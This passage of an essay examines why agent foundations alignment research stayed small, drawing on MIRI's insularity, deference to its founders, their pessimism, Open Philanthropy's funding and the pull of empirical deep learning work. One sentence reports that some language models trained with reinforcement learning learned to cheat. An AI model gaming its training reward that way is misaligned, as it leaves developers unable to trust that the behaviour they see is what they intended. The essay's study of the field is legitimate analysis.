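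Safety researchers outside MIRI also kept to people they knew. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair found it much easier to choose people he already knew for Dovetail, because he had to vet strangers who applied. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

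But those habits were common across AI safety, which grew anyway. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, tend to rediscover existing methods because they engage too little with mainstream academic venues. Interpretability still attracted many students. Neglecting academics may have made agent foundations worse and lost it some recruits, but that alone cannot keep a research area small.

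### Deference to Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known public argument about deference concerns Yudkowsky's forecasts and began in June 2022 with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). By then Yudkowsky put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at almost 100%. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and that people should read his arguments. But he thought they should not trust this estimate more than one from any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

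Garfinkel gave several examples of Yudkowsky being confident and, in his view, wrong:

- Up to at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. He thought it plausible that economic output could then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

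Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He was especially concerned about new members of the community, who might not know how much its experts disagreed. He also worried that if outsiders thought the community was irrational or cultish, it would find it harder to attract and keep people to work on important problems.

Richard Ngo disagreed sharply in the comments. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, because they make large claims that others avoid. Ngo advised readers to adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that being unusually innovative is different from giving reliable probabilities. He later conceded that he had not properly weighed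 the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's expertise.

Whether people deferred to Yudkowsky matters more for recruitment than who was right about him, and Ngo and Garfinkel largely agreed that people did defer. Ngo thought that "a bunch of people" gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. Garfinkel pointed to the strong reaction to Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, which said humanity was almost certainly doomed but contained no significant new arguments. He could not imagine the post having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it.

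Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained in the same discussion how this could affect someone's choice of work. He thought reading a typical set of existing alignment papers had a better than 50% chance of helping a person become an effective researcher, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance below 1%. A newcomer who relied on Yudkowsky would therefore study quite different things from one who relied on Shah. Yudkowsky has often been dismissive of other people's alignment research, which is consistent with Shah's guess.

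Deference to the founders should have helped agent foundations at first. From 2014 to 2020, Yudkowsky and Soares told their readers that this kind of research was crucial to human survival, and few people had more influence on LessWrong. If many readers had chosen their work by deferring to them, the program would have had a steady supply of applicants and should have grown faster than research the founders thought little of. It didn't grow faster, so either few readers deferred enough to change careers, or those who wanted to join could not get in.

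Deference could still have done harm in those years by driving away people who disagreed with the founders. MIRI's strict requirement for shared research taste probably did this to some extent. Kosoy wrote that she had mostly not felt comfortable criticizing MIRI while it was paying her. She stressed that MIRI had never pressured her to keep quiet, and that it is unnerving to criticize the people who pay you. Employees elsewhere feel this too, but in agent foundations one employer paid most of the people who knew the subject well enough to criticize it, so outsiders heard less disagreement than there was.

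Other accounts make MIRI sound less uniform. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski disagreed with colleagues who thought secrecy sped up their research. It seemed to him to slow the work significantly, because nobody outside could respond to it. He also reported that several people inside MIRI had encouraged him to continue roughly what he was doing, even though its leaders had lost faith in that work. MIRI's January 2024 explanation of its turn to policy included a dissent from a staff member named Lisa, who thought MIRI's greater strength was research and that it should keep a substantial focus there. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away, but one researcher expected it to take 52.

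People also disagree about how MIRI treats its critics. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that MIRI tended to ignore its strongest critics, and that many people had probably given up trying to engage with it. Another answered that MIRI had published more dialogues with its critics than almost any other organization in the field.

The strongest evidence against deference is that people doing this research often thought most of the others were taking the wrong approach. Wentworth, Kosoy and Garrabrant each built a different theory, and none simply carried out a plan of Yudkowsky's. But people who disagree about methods can still share unexamined assumptions. One reader of the 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds. The reader compared them to physicists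 in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, because they all took absolute rest for granted.

This reader greatly admired Yudkowsky's essays but thought they got some basic commitments wrong. If so, the program needed people who had never read the essays, but it recruited mostly from their readers.

### Manners, reading lists and Harry Potter

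MIRI knew that its outlook put people off. Its 2018 update ends with a note on "inferential distance", the community's term for the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already believes and a conclusion. Soares expected some people to come round slowly, but he wrote that many others found MIRI's outlook "pointlessly weird/silly/wrong" and never changed their minds. He also allowed that everyone at MIRI might have "got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas."

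All three written works he suggested to newcomers were by Yudkowsky. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* is a collection of his essays, and *Inadequate Equilibria* is a short book about when to trust one's own judgment over that of experts and institutions. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a very long fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. None teaches the mathematics of agents, for which MIRI had a separate research guide.

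Anyone who wanted to know why MIRI cared about a theorem therefore had to read a good deal of one man's writing on how to think. A student with free time might enjoy this, but a logic professor who had picked up the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar would probably not read a Harry Potter novel to learn the paper's purpose. Soares was recruiting people who could spend months or years absorbing a worldview, and such people are mostly young and not yet committed to another subject.

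Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as wary of alignment researchers as people are of a stranger who hopes to convert them. Krueger said that most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". He has also written that some established researchers think people on LessWrong know too little to realize how little they know. Open Philanthropy believed that some MIRI staff had behaved unprofessionally in ways that risked making mainstream researchers more dismissive, though it gave no details.

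Some respondents to a survey about the AI safety movement's mistakes complained that its jargon was off-putting and made the community sound like a cult. Their examples included "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, and "HPMOR", the usual abbreviation for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. A safety researcher who went through the findings disagreed, saying the jargon was useful and safety people needed to become more charismatic and better at explaining themselves.

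None of these people was talking specifically about agent foundations. Saphra and Krueger were describing how academics saw alignment in general, which shared many of the same manners and much of the same reading. Alignment has since become very popular. Transformer reported that applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Other kinds of safety research attracted people despite these manners once newcomers could join a company or a university group where almost nobody behaved that way. Agent foundations had no comparable place to send them, so its manners may have hurt its recruiting more.

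The same writings that put some people off were the community's best recruiting tool. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter story with their decision to enter the field. The story reached people who would never have read a technical report. LessWrong had drawn in Soares in a similar way.

Nobody knows how many mathematicians read a few chapters or forum posts and wanted nothing to do with the people who wrote them, so the number who joined is not a measure of how many were put off. But Yudkowsky's writing persuaded many capable people to work on AI safety, and most of them chose some part of it other than agent foundations. They had read the books and did not mind the community's manners, so neither explains their choice.

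### How the founders lost hope

In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough fundamental confusion in time. He described the next several years as a rare scientific opportunity and urged people to join. MIRI's leaders became much gloomier after the newer, engineering-heavy research failed in 2020. In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

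On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarized his position as being that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. On this summary, he held that people should still try to maximize the "log odds" of survival, a measure on which raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, and that they can best do so by thinking of their efforts as a way to die with more dignity. The reply described this last idea as demotivating and depressing, and favored concentrating on whatever chances remained. Another reader reported that the post had brought them to tears.

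MIRI did not tell people to stop doing research. Later that year a member of its staff said that several lines of work offered "a tiny scrap of hope", and that MIRI would make sure such work had funding if nobody else was paying for it. But none offered enough hope for MIRI to concentrate on it. MIRI's leaders were so open because they thought survival would be more likely if the people working on AI risk were more candid with each other.

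This loss of hope affected hiring well before the team closed. According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In those years AI safety had plenty of money, many people were entering the field, and MIRI was still by far the largest employer of agent foundations researchers.

The same update called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky went further, believing that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Some of their colleagues were more hopeful.

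The agent foundations team left six months later. MIRI praised its "stellar work" but explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. When MIRI (2024) posted this news on LessWrong, one reader asked why an organization campaigning for a pause in AI development would drop the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the research existed.

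Lack of money does not seem to have kept people out. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of the year that it had not needed to raise funds for some time and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5–7 million in 2025. It planned to hire more communications specialists and researchers on AI governance.

### Did their pessimism put newcomers off?

Kosoy thinks insularity and deference to the founders did keep people out. She argued in December 2024 that agent foundations has broad goals that are essential to any serious approach to alignment, but that many people concluded from MIRI's defeat that every approach like it was doomed. MIRI had started the program and was its best-known advocate, so outsiders treated the two as the same. She considered this a mistake, because MIRI had failed partly through its own shortcomings. She also thought MIRI's extreme pessimism was overconfident, since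 nobody understands AI or agency well enough to be so sure.

One exchange on LessWrong shows someone reasoning in the way she described. A participant pointed out that MIRI had plenty of money for technical safety research but had decided that such research was not worth funding. Because MIRI had long experience, the participant thought this decision should count in any discussion of less popular approaches to safety. Another person agreed that the work MIRI used to fund would probably yield little, but was optimistic about several other theories of agents and learning, including natural abstractions. As far as this person knew, most of these had never interested Yudkowsky or Soares. The same person added that people who could not defend MIRI's position without citing MIRI should trust that position far less.

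Kosoy also thought that the pessimism drained people's motivation. It led them to think that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume that MIRI was wrong. This can steer people away from agent foundations, because someone who assumes that MIRI is wrong will most easily imagine that alignment is fairly easy and that existing methods can handle it, and will then work on those methods. But MIRI could be right that alignment needs new theory and wrong only about whether there is enough time to develop it, in which case agent foundations is a good choice. A newcomer who has heard only the founders' gloomy account and the optimists' reply may never consider this possibility.

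The reader who had compared alignment researchers to the ether physicists also worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to try difficult and original work. The same reader pointed out that conceptual breakthroughs often look sudden from the outside. In 1905, for instance, Einstein published special relativity and several other major results.

These are signs that the founders' pessimism may have deterred people, but they come from a handful of individuals, and nobody has identified a newcomer who would otherwise have joined. The fall in headcount between 2023 and 2025 isn't evidence of deterrence, because it reflects only the end of MIRI's team. Interest in AI safety as a whole rose steeply over the same period, even though Yudkowsky had been just as gloomy about the rest of the field. His pessimism evidently did not stop people from working on alignment,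 though it may have influenced which part they chose.

Pessimism can also explain only part of the program's small size, because the founders were hopeful until about 2020 and the program was small throughout those years. After that, their loss of hope probably hurt the program more through MIRI's own decisions than through its effect on readers. If MIRI had doubled its team of about 10 during the boom, agent foundations would have had about 28 researchers in 2023 instead of 18, and some of the new ones might have carried on elsewhere after 2024.

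Some supporters thought the separation could be healthy. One had drafted an open letter against it but decided, after talking to the team, that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work and could raise its own money. Another thought they might get grants more easily from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. But the new organization these supporters hoped for did not appear. A small network set up for several former MIRI researchers received little funding, and the researchers mostly applied for grants individually. A student who wanted to join the program in the second half of 2024 would have found some of its best-known researchers looking for jobs.

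## How strongly did deep learning, money and jobs pull people towards empirical work?

A student looking for AI safety work in late 2024 could find almost no agent foundations jobs, but could apply to companies, university groups and fellowships that did empirical alignment work. Neural networks gave researchers real systems to test and made theory that ignored such systems look less relevant. Funders paid laboratories and university groups to do this testing. Two years of work on Löb's theorem also prepared people for very little else, while those who had learned to train models could usually find another well-paid job if a career in safety didn't work out.

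### Real systems to test

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI came long before anyone could test them. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Richard Ngo on LessWrong, gives DeepDream, a program that filled pictures with dog-like shapes, as the first relevant experiment its author could think of. Most of the evidence came after 2024, when companies trained language models heavily with reinforcement learning and some learned to cheat. So a researcher who chose theory in 2014 was giving up few relevant experiments.

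By about 2020 the choice looked different, a change Ngo traces in *What just happened?*, his sequence of posts on the history of alignment. Paul Christiano made most of the public case for studying "prosaic AGI", meaning AI of human-level generality that engineers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. At OpenAI, he and others trained AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' behavior, starting with simple tasks in toy environments and moving on to language models. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. A newcomer could quickly understand that result and start trying to improve on it.

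Such success changed what people expected alignment to require. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that aligning these systems would probably go the same way. Aschenbrenner was criticising Christiano, who had left OpenAI and gone back to mathematical theory, rather than MIRI. But hacks worked in deep learning because researchers could see at once whether they had helped, and theorists worry that nobody will be able to see this with a system much more capable than the people checking it.

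A harsher critic on the forum compared MIRI's work in the 2010s to Cyc, a long-running project to build AI from hand-written facts and rules, which academics had stopped taking seriously. MIRI was doing something quite different, proving theorems about ideal reasoners, but a young machine learning researcher probably saw both as the approach that had lost to deep learning.

Ngo thinks people drew the wrong conclusion from deep learning's success. He points out that "prosaic AGI" was both a forecast and a research strategy, and only the forecast has come true. On his reading, MIRI and Christiano both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch, so it seemed useless once engineers were going to build AI without it. Ngo now works on agent foundations because he hopes to use that understanding to align neural networks that other people have built.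 His plan is coherent, but it needs a theory of agents that applies to neural networks, and Dewey doubted in 2017 that MIRI's theory would.

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, also counted it as a significant mistake that he, Open Philanthropy and various other groups had pushed for engagement with machine learning researchers' way of seeing the problem. According to the reply to him, there was probably no better option, because a new way of seeing a subject rarely displaces an old one until experiments favor it. This seems right about recruitment, since before 2020 MIRI could offer a skeptical machine learning researcher arguments and theorems, but no experiment that would have surprised them.

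Deep learning's pull was still fairly weak in those years, at least as a reason to expect advanced AI soon. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met saw the company's mission to build general AI as an eccentricity. In 2019 Jan Leike argued in a talk to its safety team that general AI was about six years away, and as far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody there except Shane Legg, one of the founders, was sympathetic.

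### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for most of its grants. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have paid for 4 to 6 more researchers. The table compares that grant with others to MIRI, universities and OpenAI.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | about 1 year | $0.5 million |
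| Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10 million |
| Yoshua Bengio and others, Montreal | 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $0.6 million |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $0.33 million |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $0.36 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
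| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| Russell's center, renewal | 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.4 million |

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant that paid five-sixths of the yearly sum it had turned down in 2016, and meant it to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy let a committee set the size of an additional grant in 2019, and expected MIRI to spend part of that money on its summer fellows program, workshops and internships.

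The grants also show that Open Philanthropy preferred empirical work, even when it was funding MIRI. One of its reasons for supporting MIRI in 2016 was that the grant would add to the supply of safety researchers without, in general, drawing them away from places where Open Philanthropy guessed they would do more good, "such as top AI labs." Another was that MIRI's research might improve, because some of its staff had started on a machine learning agenda.

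Money for universities probably bought more newcomers per dollar than money for MIRI. Open Philanthropy paid for Liang to work with three graduate students, and wanted to build "a pipeline for younger researchers" and establish AI safety as a field. Its Berkeley grant supported four more students, and Levine and Dragan each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on the project. The two grants totaled $2.8 million. Some of the students would later have students of their own. Universities also supply applicants, supervisors and a degree that other employers recognize, while MIRI had to find and train its own people.

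OpenAI's grant was the largest by far. In return, Open Philanthropy (2017) got a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy expected that close ties to a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers open to people who wanted to do it. OpenAI also had plenty of other income, while small nonprofits like MIRI had few other large donors. This put the nonprofits at a disadvantage, because Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to supply too much of any one organization's budget.

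Companies could also pay more than MIRI or a university. Ngo recalled in an interview that many of his colleagues at DeepMind would otherwise have been professors, but could do the same work there for more pay and an easier life. The independent researcher who reported living on grants of about $90,000 a year was doing well for agent foundations. The pay gap must have widened since. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and another that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Nearly all of this spending pays for work on neural networks, and philanthropists can't match it.

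Mathematical research could still get funding if it dealt with neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave $1,557,000 in two grants to Timaeus, which applies Watanabe's theory of learning to neural networks. By 2026 the same funder was also supporting a little agent foundations research, as part of its grant to Resolution.

### Did Open Philanthropy follow prestige?

Ngo blames Karnofsky's funding decisions for making agent foundations marginal. He argued in August 2026 that Karnofsky heard MIRI's case about advanced AI in 2007 but did not take it seriously for eight years, mainly because no impressive experts endorsed it. Karnofsky changed his mind after prominent people, including some machine learning researchers, praised *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have learned to put less weight on prestige, and that the obvious people to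 fund were those who had been right early. Instead, Karnofsky sent most of the money to prestigious institutions, and MIRI ended up as a small part of the field it had founded.

Ngo supports this with several comparisons, and the grant records mostly bear out his numbers but not always what he takes them to mean.

He writes that Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had received twice as much as MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $1,186,000, but the money was for outside research proposals. According to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk. So the grant mostly did not fund a rival of MIRI.

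He also writes that Russell received ten times as much as MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* gives the grant to Russell's center as eleven times the size of MIRI's, but spread over five years. Per year it was a little over twice MIRI's grant, and from 2017 MIRI received more per year than Russell's center.

For 2017, Ngo counts $3.75 million in funding for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI, which makes MIRI's share about 9%. But most of this imbalance is due to OpenAI, and without it MIRI's share is 27%. MIRI also received about twice as much per year as Bengio and his colleagues, who ran one of the leading deep learning groups, so the funding did not simply follow prestige.

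The $30 million grant to OpenAI fits his argument much better. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and thought OpenAI's real gain was acceptance as a safety project. Ngo adds that the grant looks small beside the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI, but that only about $133 million of the pledge reportedly arrived, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of that. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

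The best evidence for Ngo's view may be the 2017 grant to MIRI, which he cites only for its size. Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's yearly funding largely because of one admired researcher's review of logical induction. A funder that cannot judge the work itself has to rely on other people's judgment, and in practice this gave respected machine learning researchers a large say in how much MIRI received.

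But relying on respected people sometimes worked. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum thread about the Montreal grant, one commenter recalled finding Bengio "pretty dismissive" of AI risk three years earlier. A conference that the Future of Life Institute held in 2017 seems to have changed Bengio's mind. David Krueger, then one of his graduate students, was already running safety meetups in Montreal. A grant to a famous professor could reach students who would never have heard of MIRI.

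Wei Dai, an early writer on decision theory, replied to Ngo's post that MIRI was also bad at strategy. In the early 2010s MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and Dai thought a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, Dai cited the lack of a clear retraction and the account of someone who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Ngo answered that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and MIRI did no harm by getting stuck there. Ngo's answer is a good defense of MIRI's caution but a weak reason to give it more money.

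Another reader doubted that a theory of intelligence could be as neat as physics, and expected it to rest on absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that people would have doubted a law as simple as Newton's before Newton found it. Someone else pointed out that few people have seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the effort that has gone into deep learning. Both replies show that a simple theory is possible, but a funder in 2016 had to guess how likely one was, with MIRI's limited progress as evidence.

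Commenters also disagreed about what the problem was. One thought it was having a single major funder, while another thought it was how much that funder's agenda conflicted with that of the field's founders. Either way, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down in those years had few other places to apply for funding.

Ngo admits that he could seem to be arguing for his own interests. But he dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years before writing, partly for the reasons he gives in the sequence.

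### MIRI had money in 2021 and did not grow

Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle to the growth of agent foundations. In 2021, MIRI had enough to skip its fundraiser, but its agent foundations team did not grow. MIRI was not trying to expand the team, so more money would not have helped by then. A supporter of the program, commenting on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, was puzzled that so little was happening outside MIRI when people kept hearing about "almost limitless financial resources".

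More money might have helped earlier. By Open Philanthropy's figures, each extra researcher in 2016 would have cost $250,000 to $375,000 a year, including overheads. Six more would have raised the program's peak from about 18 researchers to 24, or from about 3% to 4% of technical AI safety in 2023. To keep its 2016 share of 9%, agent foundations would have needed about 52 researchers by 2023. The extra 34 would have cost roughly $9–13 million a year, about what Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI.

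MIRI never asked for anything on that scale, since its 2016 target was 13 to 17 researchers. It told Open Philanthropy that beyond that number it would like to put $5 million into prizes. The founders' own plans ruled out a few dozen researchers, many more than the few the program lost because of Open Philanthropy's doubts.

But grants and company salaries also made other kinds of safety research grow, which gave people who cared about AI risk somewhere else to go. MIRI's ample funds in 2021 don't rule out this effect. The growth of other safety research helps explain the program's falling share from about 2017, but not why there were so few agent foundations researchers in 2015, when hardly anyone was paying for empirical safety work either.

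### Skills that keep their value

*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* described the career problem from a newcomer's point of view. Someone who trains for machine learning safety and fails can still use some of that training in a highly paid industry job. They can also take such a job first and gain useful experience while they wait for an opening in safety. Many countries offer scholarships, loans or income support for the relevant degrees. Someone who studies agent foundations and fails has gained no skills or reputation that would help with anything else. Even a grant to try out research for a few months was probably easier to get for a machine learning project, because credibility was easier to establish in that field.

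Better fallback options can draw a student to machine learning even if she prefers agent foundations. As a made-up example, suppose she has a 30% chance of getting a safety job on either path and values that job at 100. If she fails on the machine learning path, she can take an ordinary machine learning job, which is worth 60 to her. If she fails in agent foundations, she has to start again with no useful skills, which is worth 20. The machine learning path is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, and agent foundations 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. For the two to be equal, she would need a 65% chance of success in agent foundations, or would have to value the job there at about 193.

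Some people believed that agent foundations was twice as important as anything else, and the argument would not have deterred them. It would have deterred people who were merely curious, as most people are when they start in a field. It also applies less to people who were already well qualified, because a logician with a permanent post or a programmer who could go back to Google had something to fall back on whatever they studied next. So the argument explains the absence of students better than the absence of professors.

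This problem existed from the start, since machine learning skills were already valuable in 2014. It therefore helps to explain why the program was small both before and after the boom in safety funding.

### Wentworth's account of the drift to easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on easy problems that have little to do with human survival, and tried to explain why. His explanation does not depend on any funder's taste for prestige.

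His main explanation was a selection effect, which he illustrated with two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, though it is hard to measure whether they make anyone safer. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he stays.

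A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and funders renew grants only for people who have something to show. If 20% of the people on hard problems and 70% of those on easy problems get renewed each round, then after two rounds 4 people remain on hard problems and 49 on easy ones. More than nine in ten of the remaining people work on easy problems, although no funder meant to favor either group.

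Wentworth says companies choose among theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build advanced AI will listen to several safety thinkers and adopt the theory most compatible with going ahead. The company then hires people to work on that theory.

Wentworth did not think selection explained everything, because he saw newcomers avoiding the hard problems from the beginning. In his account, they glimpse the real difficulty, see nowhere to start, and switch within seconds to something easier. They then justify the switch, for example by arguing that the easier problem will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder one. He blamed this largely on recruitment through effective altruism's student clubs, which brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thought progress on the hard problems took roughly the ability and knowledge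 of a physics postdoc, which few people could acquire without years of technical study.

This fits agent foundations well in that the program offered beginners few problems they could make visible progress on, so most who tried it would have ended up like Alice. But the selection Wentworth describes only removes people who have started, and agent foundations also attracted few people to begin with. His account of newcomers turning away from hard problems addresses some of that, though it relies on what he imagines they are thinking, and he apologized in advance to researchers who would find it unfair.

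A later reviewer on LessWrong did find Wentworth's post unfair. The reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a correct preference for problems on which people could make progress. The reviewer saw the post as mostly a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for physics-style approaches. Another reviewer found the account of selection and recruitment insightful, but thought that people also do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting "the problem" directly.

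Even an organizer of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth had praised, was uncomfortable with his verdict. The organizer thought research on AI debate was vitally important and work on interpreting neural networks was exciting. Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Wentworth that theorists needed their own community, but she wanted it to include experiments that test their proposals.

The field probably did select for tractable work, as any field would if its funders wanted to see results. Whether this did harm depends on whether the easier problems were the right ones to work on, and Wentworth's own model allows that they might be. The effect on recruitment is the same either way.

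### What short forecasts do to slow research

A theory that takes decades is useful only if it is finished before the systems it is meant to make safe are built. The possibility of transformative AI within 20 years was one reason the 2016 advisors doubted MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy used the same possibility to justify its grant to OpenAI, because it thought that AI risk would matter far more in that case and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important.

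A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The table gives the chance of finishing a theory that needs 15 years, and an experimental project that needs 2, before it arrives.

| Median forecast for advanced AI | 15-year theory | 2-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years away | 71% | 95% |
| 10 years away | 35% | 87% |
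| 5 years away | 13% | 76% |

For someone who expects AI in about 30 years, the delay reduces the theory's value relative to the project by only a quarter. For someone who expects it in 5 years, the theory has to be about six times as useful as the project to be worth the same. The delay probably discouraged people mostly after 2020, since before then few researchers expected advanced AI soon. It also affected people who agreed with MIRI about everything else, including MIRI's own leaders, who gave up the research when they no longer expected results in time.

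The model leaves out two points in the theorists' favor. Part of a theory may be useful before the whole is finished. And if most people are preparing for AI to arrive within a few years, one more researcher might do more good by preparing for it to take longer, because hardly anyone else is. Ngo thinks fear plays a part too, and that people stop considering slower work when they feel they must have an impact soon.

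AI systems that can do mathematics make the choice between theory and empirical work harder to judge. They might do 15 years of theoretical work in a few years, which would improve the program's prospects, but a student who expects that has less reason to spend years learning to do the theory herself.

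## What happened when others tried to widen recruitment?

In late 2024, a student looking for a job in agent foundations would have found almost none. Two years later, she could apply for a month of teaching in London, a month of discussion in a Czech chateau, or a paid fellowship of ten weeks or more. People outside MIRI ran all of these programs, and each removed at least one obstacle that newcomers had complained about. The results are only a rough test of which obstacles mattered, because most programs changed several things at once and recruited while AI safety as a whole was growing quickly.

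### Should it become a normal academic field?

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a written conversation on LessWrong in November 2023, three researchers discussed how to strengthen the field. They took the value of the work for granted and used the field's name broadly, for any conceptual or formal research on agency and alignment, not only MIRI's logic and decision theory. One of them asked whether the field should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic subject. This participant argued that few people had tried to find a good mathematical theory of agency, so there was little evidence that it was out of reach, and that many more people with different kinds of expertise should try. The three also wondered whether the name was "cursed" and mentioned "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics" as replacements.

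Their most concrete idea was "Reverse MATS". In the MATS fellowship, experienced alignment researchers train junior ones. In Reverse MATS, a junior person who had read a lot about alignment would become a research assistant to an established academic in, say, information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The assistant would know the standard mistakes. For example, newcomers often assume that a trained model's goal must be whatever its training rewarded, and a busy professor could build a whole research plan on that assumption.

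The participants expected trouble finding professors. Academics who already knew someone in alignment, or worked on something obviously related, might agree. For the rest, no introduction to the subject looked respectable enough to justify a project. One participant thought ideas, rather than money, would win academics over. They would have to see that a problem was interesting, solvable and, above all, could be tackled with the methods they already had. If so, the logicians who ignored agent foundations may never have seen a problem there that their own tools could solve.

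The three wanted recruits to care about aligning AI, because some people get absorbed in puzzles about agency that have no bearing on it. Two commenters disagreed. One wanted more people who were simply puzzled by agency, because Shannon, Darwin and Faraday had all explored their subjects openly before they had a theory. The other compared agent foundations to climate science. People may become climate scientists to reduce the harm from climate change, but a journal would not reject a good paper for having no obvious use. On that view, the program could recruit from a much larger pool of academics, because it would not first have to persuade them that AI is dangerous.

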